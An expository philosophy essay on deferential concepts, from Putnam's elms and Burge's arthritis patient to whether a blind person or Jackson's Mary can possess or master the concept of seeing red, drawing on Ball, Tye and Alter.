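# Deferential color concepts and the division of linguistic labor

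## How people use words whose meaning others know better

A deferential concept is one whose application depends on how a linguistic community uses a word, so a person can have the concept while knowing little about the things it applies to, or being wrong about them. Most people have many such concepts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether the tree outside is an elm, and a patient with muddled ideas about arthritis can still worry about his arthritis. The idea goes back to work that the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge published in the 1970s. It has opponents, but it has become a common view about words like "elm".

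Color words are a harder case. A person blind from birth can use "red" and "seeing red" in conversation and rely on sighted people to know what the words apply to. A language model trained only on text also produces sentences about red. Philosophers disagree about whether either could have a concept of seeing red on that basis, and about what such a concept would lack.

### Gold, elms and beeches

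Putnam set out his version in the essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Philosophers had assumed, he wrote, that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of rabbits. Together these assumptions imply that two people whose psychological states are exactly alike must be talking about the same things when they use the same words. Putnam thought this was false because of how people use words like "gold".

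Nearly everyone has some reason to use the word "gold", but hardly anyone can tell gold from a good imitation, or needs to. Putnam compared the community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold wedding rings, others of selling them, and others of telling whether the metal really is gold. A wearer with doubts can go to a tester. The community as a whole has the test through its testers, and that test settles what the wearer's word applies to even though she could not carry it out herself. In this division of linguistic labor, some members of a community can settle a word's reference, and the rest rely on them when they use the word. Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words of this sort, though he thought that others, such as "chair", do not work this way at all. "Water" became a word of this sort only with the rise of chemistry.

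Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same idea of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" was true of elms and his word "beech" of beeches, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. To show that nothing in his head explained this, he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its inhabitants have the two words switched. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam lives there, with the same words running through his mind and the same dispositions to speak and act, but when he says "elm" he is talking about beeches. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". Since the two men are alike inside, the difference has to come from the speakers around them.

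A better-known version of Twin Earth does not involve experts. Its lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750 no one on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that the word "water" already applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because in each place it applied to whatever was the same liquid as the local samples. So the physical world, as well as society, helps determine what words apply to. Putnam counted "red" among the words with "indexical features", meaning that what it applies to depends partly on the actual nature of the things speakers take as examples. This leaves open who the experts on red would be, if there are any. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, argues that it does not follow from the water story that a person must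 have had dealings with a thing to have a concept of it.

A speaker must meet some minimum standard to count as knowing a word. Putnam imagined someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. The word "tiger" still has tigers as its extension when he uses it, but there is not much point in talking about tigers with him, and nobody would say that he knows what the word means. On Putnam's account, a speaker who has acquired a word needs the right links to a community and an environment, and other speakers must also find his use of the word acceptable. Usually that requires knowing a stereotype, a conventional idea of what the things are like. The stereotype can be inaccurate, as it was in seventeenth-century New England, where witches were thought to make pacts with Satan and cause sickness and death. How much a speaker must know depends on the culture and the topic. English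 speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards but don't have to be able to recognize elms, while Putnam invented a tribe whose members must be able to recognize an elm to count as knowing the word for it.

It is not obvious what this standard requires for "red". Blind speakers can know that red is a color and that blood and ripe tomatoes are red. If the required stereotype consists of such information, they meet the standard. If the community requires the ability to pick out red things by looking, they have at best partly acquired the word, a possibility Putnam allowed for. Nearly all sighted adults have both the information and the ability, so it is hard to tell from everyday practice which of them matters.

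### Burge's arthritis case

Putnam's argument was mainly about what words mean. Burge extended it to what people think, which is a further step (*Tyler Burge*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), he built his argument around a visit to the doctor.

The patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, as the patient could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

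Burge then changes the patient's surroundings but not the patient. From birth until he speaks to his doctor, his body has the same history, with the same diseases and internal events. He has the same pains and visual images, and he hears and utters the same words at the same times. But in this counterfactual community, "physicians, lexicographers, and informed laymen" also apply the word "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so the use that was a mistake in the actual community is standard.

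Burge argues that when the man in the counterfactual community says he has arthritis in his thigh, he has no thoughts about arthritis. The word does not mean arthritis in his community, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. His thoughts concern some broader class of ailments, for which later writers coined the word "tharthritis". The belief he expresses is true, whereas the one he expresses in the actual community is false. Nothing inside him differs between the two situations, so what he thinks must depend in part on the people he lives among. This conclusion is social externalism, the view that which concepts a person has depends partly on relations to a linguistic community.

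Burge took the argument to be very general. *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a passage in which he lists kinds of words that he could have used in place of "arthritis", including "a color adjective". For example, a man might think that a certain brownish shade counts as red when the people around him do not, and we can then imagine him unchanged in a community that does count it as red. This looks just as convincing as the arthritis case. But the man can see color and is wrong only at the edges of "red", so he differs from a person who has never seen any color. In the arthritis case, Burge holds the patient's pains and other feelings constant while his thoughts vary. The case therefore shows that experience does not fix the content of thoughts about a disease, but it leaves open whether experience might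 fix the content of thoughts about experience.

Burge did not present the case as a proof, and Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, stresses that other readings of it are consistent. The most direct one denies that the patient ever had the concept of arthritis. Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal all argue along these lines that a man who believes arthritis can occur in a thigh has some notion of his own, and has the same notion in both communities. But this fits badly with what happens in the doctor's office. If he had been thinking of tharthritis all along, his belief about his thigh would have been true, and he should have replied that he and the doctor were using a word differently. Instead he takes himself to have been wrong about arthritis. People constantly accept correction in this way, and Sawyer counts it as a drawback of the objectors' reading that they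 have to reinterpret what all these people say and believe.

The objectors have a point, since Burge himself granted that a person with incomplete understanding also has some other content in mind that more or less captures how he understands the matter. Some philosophers build on this by holding that the patient's thought has both wide content, which depends partly on his surroundings or community, and narrow content, which any two thinkers share if they are alike inside.

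### Concepts, conceptions and deference

Putnam used the word "concept" for what an individual has in his head, so he could write that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. Social externalists need to distinguish concepts from conceptions. A concept is a component of thoughts. Someone who thinks that elms are tall and someone who doubts it both use the concept of an elm. A conception is the set of beliefs that a person associates with a concept, and it may be sparse or wrong. In these terms, Putnam had two concepts but nearly the same conception of each. Burge's patient and his doctor have the same concept of arthritis but different conceptions of it.

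A deferential concept is one that a person can have despite a thin or mistaken conception. It is less clear what the person has to do to defer. O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* discusses Ned, who believes that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. On a popular account, Ned's concept amounts to a description such as "whatever the experts around here mean by 'narcolepsy'". This gets the reference right, but it makes Ned's belief about a word, and Ned may well insist that he was thinking about a disease. The description also requires a concept of meaning, which small children probably lack when they learn from their parents that the stove runs on gas. And for Ned and his doctor to disagree about the same thought, the doctor would have to be thinking about whatever she herself means by the word, which is absurd.

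O'Madagain adds that descriptions of this sort are too easy to come by. If a neighbor he trusts told him in Uzbek that artichokes cure arthritis, he could believe that what she said was true without understanding any of it, but he could not act on the belief. By contrast, a man who knows only that artichokes are some kind of vegetable can ask a grocer for them. So the deferrer seems to need to understand something about the subject himself, as the snowball case suggested.

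People also differ in whom they defer to. The man who cannot recognize an elm is a fully competent speaker of English who lacks specialist knowledge, and he relies on botanists or foresters. Burge's patient lacks something that ordinary informed speakers know and dictionaries record, so he defers to the community's general usage. The doctor corrects him, but a well-read friend could have done so. Burge drew this distinction himself in a 1986 paper that Sawyer quotes. He said that the 1979 case involves incomplete understanding of the language, whereas the thinkers in *Other Bodies*, his treatment of Putnam's Twin Earth, are ignorant of what experts know.

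General usage is not the final authority either. The 1986 paper describes a man who can tell sofas from other things as well as anyone but comes to suspect that they are religious artifacts or works of art. He fully understands the word but has an odd theory about the objects. As far as the word's meaning goes, his theory could have been right and the accepted one wrong. Sawyer concludes that grasping a concept, which people show by applying it correctly, differs from being able to explain correctly what it applies to.

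### Three color concepts

The phrase "color concept" can refer to any of three concepts, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

The concept of red as a surface color applies to tomatoes and fire engines. A shopper uses it to ask for red paint, and a blind man uses it to ask whether the shirt he is holding is the red one.

The concept of seeing red applies to a mental state that people and animals can be in. It differs from the concept of red, which applies to objects such as tomatoes that see nothing. A person can see red even when nothing red is in front of her, as in a vivid dream. People apply the concept of seeing red to others, as when parents wonder whether their baby can see the red ball yet, and also to themselves. The belief that one is now having a red experience is a standard example of what David Chalmers, in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*,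 calls a phenomenal belief.

The concept of what seeing red is like picks out the same state, or some feature of it, by how it feels to the person in it. This is a phenomenal concept, and those who believe in such concepts hold that a person normally has to have had the experience to have the concept.

One of Chalmers's examples blurs the line between the concept of seeing red and the concept of what seeing red is like. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* he describes a "community relational concept" of red experience, which is roughly the concept of the quality that paradigmatic red things typically cause in normal members of one's community. He counts it as a phenomenal concept in a broader sense of the term, but nothing in his description requires the thinker to have experienced the quality. The concept plausibly refers to the felt quality itself, since it still picks out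 that quality in imaginary worlds where red things never cause it. A companion concept picks out the quality that red things cause in the thinker, so for a person blind from birth it would pick out nothing. But it seems that she could use the community concept to refer to what seeing red is like by way of other people. Much of the dispute among philosophers is about whether referring to it in that way is enough for having the concept of what it is like.

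### Who the experts on red are

Almost everybody relies on a few experts to identify gold, but nearly everyone can tell by looking whether something is red, and only a small minority has to rely on others. Among sighted speakers, "red" is rather like "chair", a word that everyone can apply unaided. It becomes a case of divided labor once the community includes people who cannot see. Even then it is an unusual case, because Putnam thought that the division of linguistic labor rests on an ordinary division of labor, in which some people have the job of testing metal, and nobody has the job of seeing red. A jeweler's customer could also learn to test gold by taking a course in assaying, but no course would enable a person blind from birth to tell by looking whether something is red.

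Vision scientists are the other candidates. They know which wavelengths tomatoes reflect and how the eye and brain respond, which most ordinary observers don't. Sawyer's distinction fits the two groups fairly well, since ordinary observers can apply the concept and scientists can say more about what it applies to. But ordinary observers seem to have the stronger claim to know what color a surface is. If an instrument classed ripe tomatoes with grass, people would conclude that the instrument was faulty. Scientists can correct an observer about a single case by pointing out that the lighting is misleading or that he is color-blind, but they then rely on how things look to normal observers in good light.

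Authority about the state of seeing red is more evenly shared, since people can usually say whether they see red and scientists can say what happens in them when they do. Knowledge of wavelengths and nerve cells may give no authority about what seeing red is like. The relevant authority would then be anyone who has had the experience, however little else they know.

Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary puts the two kinds of expertise in different people. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about color and color vision from black-and-white books and screens. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts therefore leave something out. His target was physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but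 the story matters just as much for what it suggests about concepts. In her room Mary knows more about seeing red than any sighted layman does, and she can talk about it with anyone. If she still lacks a concept that the layman has, scientific expertise does not supply it. David Papineau adds that when Mary sees a red rose, she may acquire a phenomenal concept of the experience without knowing that this is the one people call "seeing something red", so she cannot yet describe it with the words she has used for years.

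Higher-order thought theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought that she is in it, such as the thought that she is seeing red. If the concepts in that thought determine how the state appears to her, defenders of the theory need to know whether a concept whose meaning she relies on others to know could also determine this.

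## The view that no experience of red is needed to have the concept

Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that a person who has never seen red can have the same concepts that sighted people use to think about seeing red. She can get them, they say, as most people get the concept of an elm, by picking up the words and relying on others. Philosophers who believe in phenomenal concepts disagree. They hold a modern version of a doctrine found in John Locke, who denied that anyone could frame the idea of a scent he had never smelt, and David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that a blind man "can form no notion of colours".

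Ball's *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009) gives the more detailed of the two arguments. Tye, who had defended phenomenal concepts in earlier work, published his argument the same year in the book *Consciousness Revisited*. Alter's *Tye's new take on the puzzles of consciousness* describes the two arguments as essentially the same.

### Ball's criterion

Many physicalists used phenomenal concepts to answer Jackson's argument about Mary. They said that when she first sees red, she learns no new fact and only gains a new concept of something she already knew about. Someone who knows that Mark Twain was a writer, and then learns that Samuel Clemens was one, has a new thought, but the same fact makes both thoughts true. Mary's new thought about red could be like that. This reply works only if she could not have had the concept in her room. Ball thinks that Jackson's argument depends on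 the same assumption, so physicalists who give up phenomenal concepts lose a popular reply but no longer need it.

The simplest way to state the assumption is that a phenomenal concept refers to a type of experience, and that only people who have had the experience can have the concept. Some believers in phenomenal concepts would reject this wording. They allow that brain surgery or a miracle might give someone the concept, or they hold that it refers to the color of a tomato as we experience it and not to the experience. Ball words his criterion to suit them as well. A concept C is phenomenal only if:

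1. there is a type of experience, e, and a property, p, such that particular experiences count as being of type e because of some relation they have to p;
2. C refers to p;
3. in normal circumstances, a human being must have had an experience of type e to possess C.

In the case of red, e is the experience of red. Philosophers who think the concept refers to a felt quality can take p to be the quality that experiences of red have. Those who think it refers to a color of objects can take p to be the color that these experiences represent.

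Ball attacks the third clause. He quotes several leading defenders who assert something very close to it, and he argues that the most popular theories of phenomenal concepts imply it. On one theory, a person refers to the quality through her ability to recognize it, and on another, her thought contains a sample of it. In either case, she would normally need to have had the experience. To show that a concept fails the third clause, Ball only has to describe an ordinary way of getting the concept without the experience. He thinks there is such a way for every candidate, and concludes that no concept meets the criterion.

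His standard for having a concept is a low one, since a person only has to be able to use it in her thoughts.

### Public words and private qualities

Ball first argues that ordinary words express the concepts people use to think about their experiences. When Mary finally sees a red rose, she can say "That is what it's like to see red", and any English speaker will understand her. Believers in phenomenal concepts disagree about which part of the sentence expresses the phenomenal concept. Ball assumes for the sake of argument that it is "red", and says his reasoning would apply equally to the other candidates. "That" is an unpromising candidate if it just picks out whatever the speaker is attending to, because Mary could already use it that way in her room.

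Ned Block had given a reason to doubt that any public word could express a phenomenal concept. Suppose people's color experiences differ so much that tomatoes give one person the experience that the sky gives another. Neither person has a better claim that "red" names his or her own experience. And because "red" is a word in a public language, it cannot have a different meaning for each of them. If phenomenal concepts have no public words, nobody can acquire them by deferring to other speakers.

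Ball replies that Block introduces such a word himself. In a later paper, Block uses the letter "Q" for the way his current pain feels, and intends it to express a phenomenal concept. Once the letter is in print, others can pick it up. Ball imagines a counterpart of Mary who has never felt pain. She reads Block, comes to accept the sentence "Q is painful", and is willing to let Block correct her about Q. It would be natural to say that she believes that Q is painful, and in the case of elms and beeches, such a belief is enough for having the concept.

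This answers the claim that phenomenal concepts cannot be put into words, but it does not settle what "red" would refer to if people's experiences did vary so much. Perhaps the phrase "what it's like to see red" would then refer to no single quality. But that would be as much of a problem for sighted speakers as for Mary, so it gives no reason to think they have a concept she lacks.

### Mistakes about red and about pain

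The second step is to show that these concepts are deferential. Ball begins with people who call certain orange things red but accept correction when other speakers object. Like Burge, who had used a similar example, he holds that these people have the ordinary concept of red and are wrong about which things it applies to.

A critic could say that this is true only of concepts of surfaces, so Ball adds examples of mistakes about experience itself. He says it is surprisingly common to believe that nausea is a kind of pain. People who believe this can argue about it with others, and many would change their minds if someone corrected them, so it seems that they have the same concept of pain as everyone else. Some philosophers even hold that there are no experiences. If they are consistent, they never apply any concept of an experience to anything, yet they must have such concepts to disagree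 with the rest of us.

In *Are Phenomenal Concepts Perspectival?*, Elpidorou objects to Tye's version of the argument because everyone in these examples has presumably seen red or felt pain. He describes Abby, who has seen only blue, green and orange. She looks at an object that is more red than orange and says that this is what it is like to experience orange. She has overextended her concept of orange, which she got by seeing orange things. To overextend the concept of red, she would already need to have it, and her mistake would not tell us how she got it. Elpidorou concludes that such mistakes show that people can have a concept of an experience while only partly understanding the concept, but not that they can have it without ever having had the experience.

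Tye thought that someone can have the concept of red without having seen red, just as someone can have the concept of a beech without having come across one. He seems to be right, but his opponents deny this, and the fact that people misapply "red" to borderline shades does not settle the matter. The case for the view has to rest on people like Mary, who have never seen red, and on whether they use the word in the way that Burge's patient uses "arthritis".

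The most natural reason for thinking that Mary's concept must be a different one is that experiences of red did not cause it, it has no images of red attached to it, and it does not help her recognize red things. Ball accepts all this but replies that the same is true of Putnam's concept of beeches. It did not come from looking at beeches and would not have helped him find one in a wood, yet he had the same concept as a forester. Anyone who thinks red is different in this respect has to explain why.

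### Three arguments about Mary

Ball then adapts three of Burge's arguments about arthritis to Mary. His opponents have to say that before her release Mary uses "red" to express a different concept, which she merely believes is the one other people express with the word.

In her room, Mary might think "I don't know what it's like to see red". After her release she thinks "I know what it's like to see red". The second thought seems to be the exact denial of the first, which is possible only if both contain the same concepts. Ball considers the objection that the two thoughts are related more loosely, like not knowing that Hesperus is bright and knowing that Phosphorus is bright. Both names refer to Venus, but a person can have different attitudes under the two names. He replies that Mary could truly say after her release, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." The final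 "I know" takes its object from the first half of the sentence, so "red" cannot change its meaning between the two halves. By contrast, someone who once had only the concept of Hesperus, and wondered whether Hesperus was bright, cannot truly report that he used to wonder whether Phosphorus was bright.

This is good evidence that Mary's question stays the same, but weaker evidence about the answer. A detective can say that he used to wonder who wrote a letter and now knows, even if he had never heard of the writer and had no concept of her when he began. Mary's answer could likewise contain a concept that was not in her question. Tye later accepted something like this. According to De Sá Pereira's *In Defense of Type-A Materialism* (2016), Mark Sainsbury and Tye (2012) kept the view that Mary's concept of red is the same before and after her release, but added that she gains a new demonstrative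 concept, a "this", when she first attends to her own experience of red.

Ball's second argument is that Mary can share beliefs about experiences of red with her sighted colleagues. They can all believe that ripe tomatoes typically cause such experiences, that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet, and that no number is what it is like to see red. They could not share these beliefs if "red" expressed one concept for her and another for them. Shared beliefs about the English word would not explain the agreement, because people can agree without sharing a language. Burge's patient and a doctor who speaks only Chinese can both believe that arthritis is a disease, and a Chinese speaker who has never heard the word "red" can presumably agree with Mary about tomatoes. According to de Sá Pereira, Tye's main reason for counting color concepts as deferential was that people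 who have never had an experience can still genuinely agree and disagree with others about it.

Ball's opponents could preserve the agreement by saying that sighted people have two concepts, the one Mary has and a phenomenal one. Ball finds this implausible because people do not notice having two sets of thoughts about red. He also doubts that the extra concept would explain anything. Philosophers attribute concepts partly to make sense of people's reasoning, and two concepts that must always apply to the same things and that a person cannot tell apart would not help explain it. Some defenders of phenomenal concepts accept that sighted people have two and try to say how they differ. Ball adds that even if they are right about sighted people, it does not follow that Mary has only one.

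The third argument concerns what Mary would learn on leaving her room. She already has detailed views about color and color experience. If leaving gives her a new concept of red, she gains a new belief to match almost every one of these. She will learn, for example, that what it is like to see red is not a number. Ball thinks this absurd, since nothing about it would surprise her. His opponents can say that she is not surprised because she already knew that whatever others express with the word "red" is not a number. He answers that she also knew there is something it is like to experience whatever they express with "red", yet she would be surprised by the thought that *that* is what it is like to see red.

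This seems the weakest of the three. A child who learns that the evening star is called Venus can immediately form many new true beliefs, such as that Venus is not a number and that Venus is not a trumpet. Gaining so many beliefs at once is not a problem, because they all follow trivially from what she knew before. Mary's surprise at what seeing red is like would need a different explanation, but both sides have to give one.

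Ball thinks his opponents can insist, without contradicting themselves, that concepts are more finely divided than anyone had supposed. But a critic of Burge could say the same about arthritis, so Ball concludes that the two cases should be treated alike. Anyone who agrees that the patient has the concept of arthritis should then agree that Mary has the concept of seeing red. This will not persuade philosophers who reject Burge's view of the patient. Elpidorou also points out that a result about concepts like that of a beech does not automatically extend to phenomenal concepts. But the second argument is harder to resist in this way, because Mary and her colleagues certainly seem to agree about tomatoes.

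### Lonely Mary

Mary might still seem to have her concept only because other people, who have seen red, have it properly. David Chalmers and an anonymous referee suggested to Ball that he could weaken the third clause of his criterion to allow people who have not had the experience to possess the concept deferentially or partially, but not fully.

Lonely Mary is a test case for this suggestion. She is like Mary, except that she has no linguistic community and has worked out all her science by herself. If people without color experience could have the concept of seeing red only by deferring to others, Lonely Mary could not have it, because she has nobody to defer to. Yet it seems she could still know all the physical facts, so a defender of Jackson might hope to revive his argument with her in place of Mary.

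Ball thinks that Lonely Mary can have the concept too. Through her research, she works out that a certain brain state, R, goes with a certain kind of experience, although her own brain has never been in R. She can then stipulate that "Q" refers to what it is like to be in R. Scientists often introduce concepts by describing what they refer to, and he sees no reason why she could not do the same. On this view, a person can have a concept of an experience without having had the experience or having anyone to defer to.

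The idea behind this view comes from Ball's earlier work on Twin Earth. Saul Kripke had proposed that a word like "gold" gets its reference at a kind of baptism, and that later speakers inherit it through a chain of use. At the baptism a speaker may point to a sample or use a description, and descriptions can pick out things nobody has come across, such as the first baby to be born next century. Burge imagined a planet where hydrogen and oxygen never combine. Its inhabitants are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills their rivers, and their chemists theorize that it is H2O. Burge judged that these people would have the concept of water although they had never had contact with it.

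The example of Lonely Mary is less secure than that of ordinary Mary in one respect. Ball, like his opponents, assumes that two different concepts can refer to the same thing, as the concepts of Hesperus and Phosphorus do. Ordinary Mary uses the same word as her sighted colleagues and is subject to the same corrections, which is a reason to think that she has the same concept. Lonely Mary's concept refers to the right experience, but she has no exchanges with sighted people that could show it to be the one they use. If the stipulation works, her case does establish that there is a second way to think about an experience one has never had. One can rely on people who have had it, or one can have a good enough theory of it.

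Ball has another reason for thinking that Lonely Mary cannot rescue the argument. Ordinary Mary, who does have a community, also seems to discover something when she sees the rose, and a concept that only Lonely Mary lacked could not explain this apparent discovery.

### A person blind from birth

Ball writes about Mary, but the way she gets her concept, by talking to people, does not depend on her knowing any science. A man blind from birth who grew up among sighted people has heard the word "red" all his life. He believes that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red in people who can see. He can argue with a sighted friend about whether babies see red before they see blue, and both would look up the answer in the same place. If he thinks limes are red and someone corrects him, he will accept that he was wrong rather than insist that he was using "red" in a sense of his own. He can also wonder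 what it is like to see red. By the standards that Burge applied to his patient, all this shows that he has the ordinary concepts of red and of seeing red. Tye, as Alter notes, counts anyone who has had color experiences as an expert for this purpose.

The blind man does have less relevant experience than Mary. She has seen black, white and gray all her life, so she knows what seeing is like and can tell that none of her own experiences is the experience of red. He has to rely on others for "seeing" and "black" as well as for "red". This is not unusual. A person can wonder whether elms are more prone to some fungus than beeches are while knowing next to nothing about any of the three. There must be some limit to this, as O'Madagain's Uzbek example suggested, but the blind man is far from it. He has experiences of touch and hearing, he knows that one experience can resemble another, and he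 knows that people can learn by sight about things that are out of reach.

Gilbert Harman, whom Ball quotes, said that a blind person lacks "the full concept of something's being red". For Harman, having the full concept means being disposed to apply it naturally and immediately on seeing something red, and nobody disputes that a blind person has no concept that works like this. Tye even thought it obvious that a person cannot fully understand the word "red" without grasping what it is like to experience red, as passages Elpidorou quotes from his book show. He denied only that someone must understand a concept fully to have it and think with it. On this reading, Harman and Tye may disagree about very little except whether the missing ability is part of having the concept. Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, uses the idea of full understanding to defend phenomenal concepts,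 arguing that mastering them requires experience. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, grants that in some sense Mary has not mastered the concept of red, but thinks the same could be said of someone who has heard of elms but never seen one.

### Having the concept without knowing what seeing red is like

None of these arguments implies that a blind man knows what it is like to see red. The first argument depends on Mary not knowing this, since she uses the concept to think, truly, that she doesn't know what it is like. In Ball's terms, she has the same concept as people who have seen red but a much poorer conception, without images or memories of red.

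He leaves open what Mary gains when she leaves the room, and philosophers who agree with him about concepts give different answers. De Sá Pereira thinks that she makes no discovery, because she already knew what it is like to see red. He says that a person can fully understand what it is like to be a dogfish without being one, provided that the person knows how dogfish sense electromagnetic fields. Most people would find this hard to believe.

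Tye thought that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience of seeing red when she leaves her room. He held that in the room she knows all the facts about what seeing red is like but does not know the experience itself, just as a person can know many facts about Istanbul without having been there. Alter asks whether she also gets new information when she becomes acquainted with the experience. If she does, acquaintance does not explain how that information could be physical. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why her release should seem such a revelation. Alter compares Mary with Murry, who learns every truth about New York from books and a perfect virtual-reality simulation before he goes there. Murry becomes acquainted with the city when he arrives, but nothing in it should particularly surprise him.

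Crane (2012), in *Tye on Acquaintance and the Problem of Consciousness*, agrees with Tye that there are no phenomenal concepts but sees no need for acquaintance. He proposes that a person can know some truths only if she has had certain experiences, even if she already has every concept needed to think them. When Mary sees the rose, she learns that this is what it is like to experience red. She uses ordinary concepts like "this", "experience" and "red", all of which she already had in her room.

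If Ball is right, a blind man's ignorance differs from that of Burge's patient, who can correct his by listening to his doctor. The blind man has the concepts, so he can learn from a sighted friend that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green. But it seems that he could keep learning such things indefinitely and still not know what it is like to see red.

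## The view that experience is needed to master the concept

Philosophers distinguish between possessing a concept and mastering it. Someone who possesses a concept can use it in thought, and someone who has mastered it also understands it well, which people do to different degrees. Burge's patient and his doctor both possess the concept of arthritis, but the doctor understands it far better. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, writes that Burge has convinced most philosophers that people can have thoughts involving concepts they have not mastered.

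In 2013 Torin Alter used this distinction to defend phenomenal concepts against Ball. He grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept of seeing red while she is still in her room. But he says she has not mastered it, and that normally she could do so only by seeing red. If this is right, a man blind from birth likewise has the concept but will never understand it as well as his sighted friends do.

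### Full concepts and mere ideas

The idea that blind people have only part of a color concept predates this dispute. Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, used it to defend functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its function, including what causes it and what it causes. A familiar objection is that a person blind from birth could know everything about the function of visual experiences and still not know what it is like to see something red. Harman answered that concepts have functions too, and that a blind person has no concept that functions as the full concept of red does. On his view, that person therefore doesn't fully understand what it is for something to be red, or what people see when they see red things, and so doesn't know everything about seeing red.

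This answer relies on the view that redness belongs to tomatoes and not to people's experiences of them. It is mainly about the concept of red as a surface color and applies to the concept of seeing red only as a consequence. It also leaves unclear what blind people do have. Ball counts Harman among the philosophers who think that nobody can have the concept without the experience, and *Mary Meets Molyneux* (Macdonald 2004) does too. But Harman's word "full" suggests that a blind person might have part of the concept, in which case Harman was talking about something like mastery.

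Mark Crimmins was more explicit in *Having Ideas and Having the Concept* (1989). According to Ball, Crimmins distinguished having an idea of something from having the concept of it, and argued that a blind person can have the idea of red but not the concept. Ball notes that Crimmins's "having an idea" is much like possessing a concept without mastering it, and that his "having the concept" is much like mastering it. So although Crimmins denies that a blind man has the concept of red and Ball says he does, they need not disagree about anything the man can think or do.

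Everyday speech gives Crimmins some support. People say that a spoiled child has no concept of money, even though the child asks for money every day. Abath proposes that saying Peter has the concept of arthritis means saying that he knows what arthritis is, and that the people in Burge's examples partly know this. A blind man would then partly know what seeing red is.

### Knowledge with and without mastery

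Alter explains his distinction by comparing Joe and Josie. Joe has heard of atoms and molecules but cannot say what they are or how chemical bonds work. Josie is an expert chemist. Both can know that water is H2O, since Joe can pick up the term "H2O" the way most people pick up "elm". But only Josie has mastered the concepts involved. Alter calls knowledge that requires such mastery "knowledgeM" and knowledge that requires only possession of the concepts "knowledgeP". Josie has both, while Joe has only knowledgeP.

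He finds it more natural to think that people hold each other to a higher standard on some occasions than on others, and he does not claim that the word "know" has two meanings. A quizmaster would give Joe the point for answering that water is H2O, but a chemistry examiner might decide that Joe did not really know it.

Mastery comes in degrees, so it will be unclear whether some people have it, but Mary's case is clear. In her room she has nothing like the mastery of ordinary sighted people, and soon after her release she has about as much as they do. Alter adds that people who have mastered a concept can still make mistakes with it or ask for help. Josie might misidentify an unusual sample, or check with another expert. He therefore thinks Ball's statement of the proposal is misleading when it says that only people who have had the experience can have the concept "non-deferentially or fully".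 Sighted people have mastered the concept of red in Alter's sense even if they sometimes ask a friend whether a shade counts as red.

On Alter's account, Mary makes progress on her release because she comes to master a concept she already had. He thinks that neither Jackson's argument nor the popular physicalist reply to it requires her to gain a new one.

### What other people can tell Mary

Ball had considered a similar proposal in 2009 and rejected it because people can learn from others despite a poor grasp of the relevant concept. Burge's patient, for example, could learn the truth about arthritis from his doctor. Likewise, if Mary understands what her colleagues tell her about seeing red and knows that they are reliable, a poor grasp of the concept should not prevent her from knowing it. Ball thought that denying this would mean giving up widely accepted principles about knowledge just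 to save the argument.

Alter agrees that Mary can learn these things from her colleagues, but only in the sense of gaining knowledgeP. He considers the principle that someone can come to know a truth by hearing it from a reliable person, even without mastering all the concepts in it. The principle is plausible for knowledgeP but not for knowledgeM. Suppose a man who knows hardly any set theory hears a theorem about regular cardinals from a set theorist he trusts. Anthony Brueckner, who used an example like this, said that the man knows only that the sentence is true, not what truth it expresses. Alter suggests that the man may know the theorem itself, but without mastery.

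Mary still differs from the patient, because the doctor could explain arthritis until her patient mastered the concept, whereas no amount of explanation would give Mary mastery of the concept of seeing red. Ball had complained that the usual examples of deference involve no such limit on explanation. Alter accepts that the limit may be unique to truths about what experiences are like, but he thinks it is what made Jackson's story interesting.

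Alter seems to be right about testimony, and Ball did not return to the subject in his reply. A blind man can know a great deal about seeing red from what people have told him, even if he understands it less well than they do. But if Mary can know all these truths in her room, as Alter's answer allows, it is harder to say what she learns when she leaves it.

### Whether Mary discovers anything

Tye presses this point with an example. He imagines telling a friend, the world's leading authority on elms, "That's an elm over there." Both of them know that it is an elm, though the friend has a much better grasp of the concept. If Tye later became the leading authority and repeated the remark, he would know only what he had known before. Likewise, Mary makes no discovery if she merely improves her grasp of a concept.

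Alter replies with an example from Thomas Nagel. Someone tells a pre-Socratic philosopher that matter is energy. She does not explain the physics, but he knows she is reliable, so we might conclude that he comes to know it. Later she teaches him the physics in detail, and he masters the concepts and gains knowledgeM of the truth he already knew in the weaker sense. Alter finds it plausible to call this a discovery and sees no reason to describe Mary's case differently. If someone refused to call it a discovery, Alter would say that it is still the kind of progress Jackson's argument requires.

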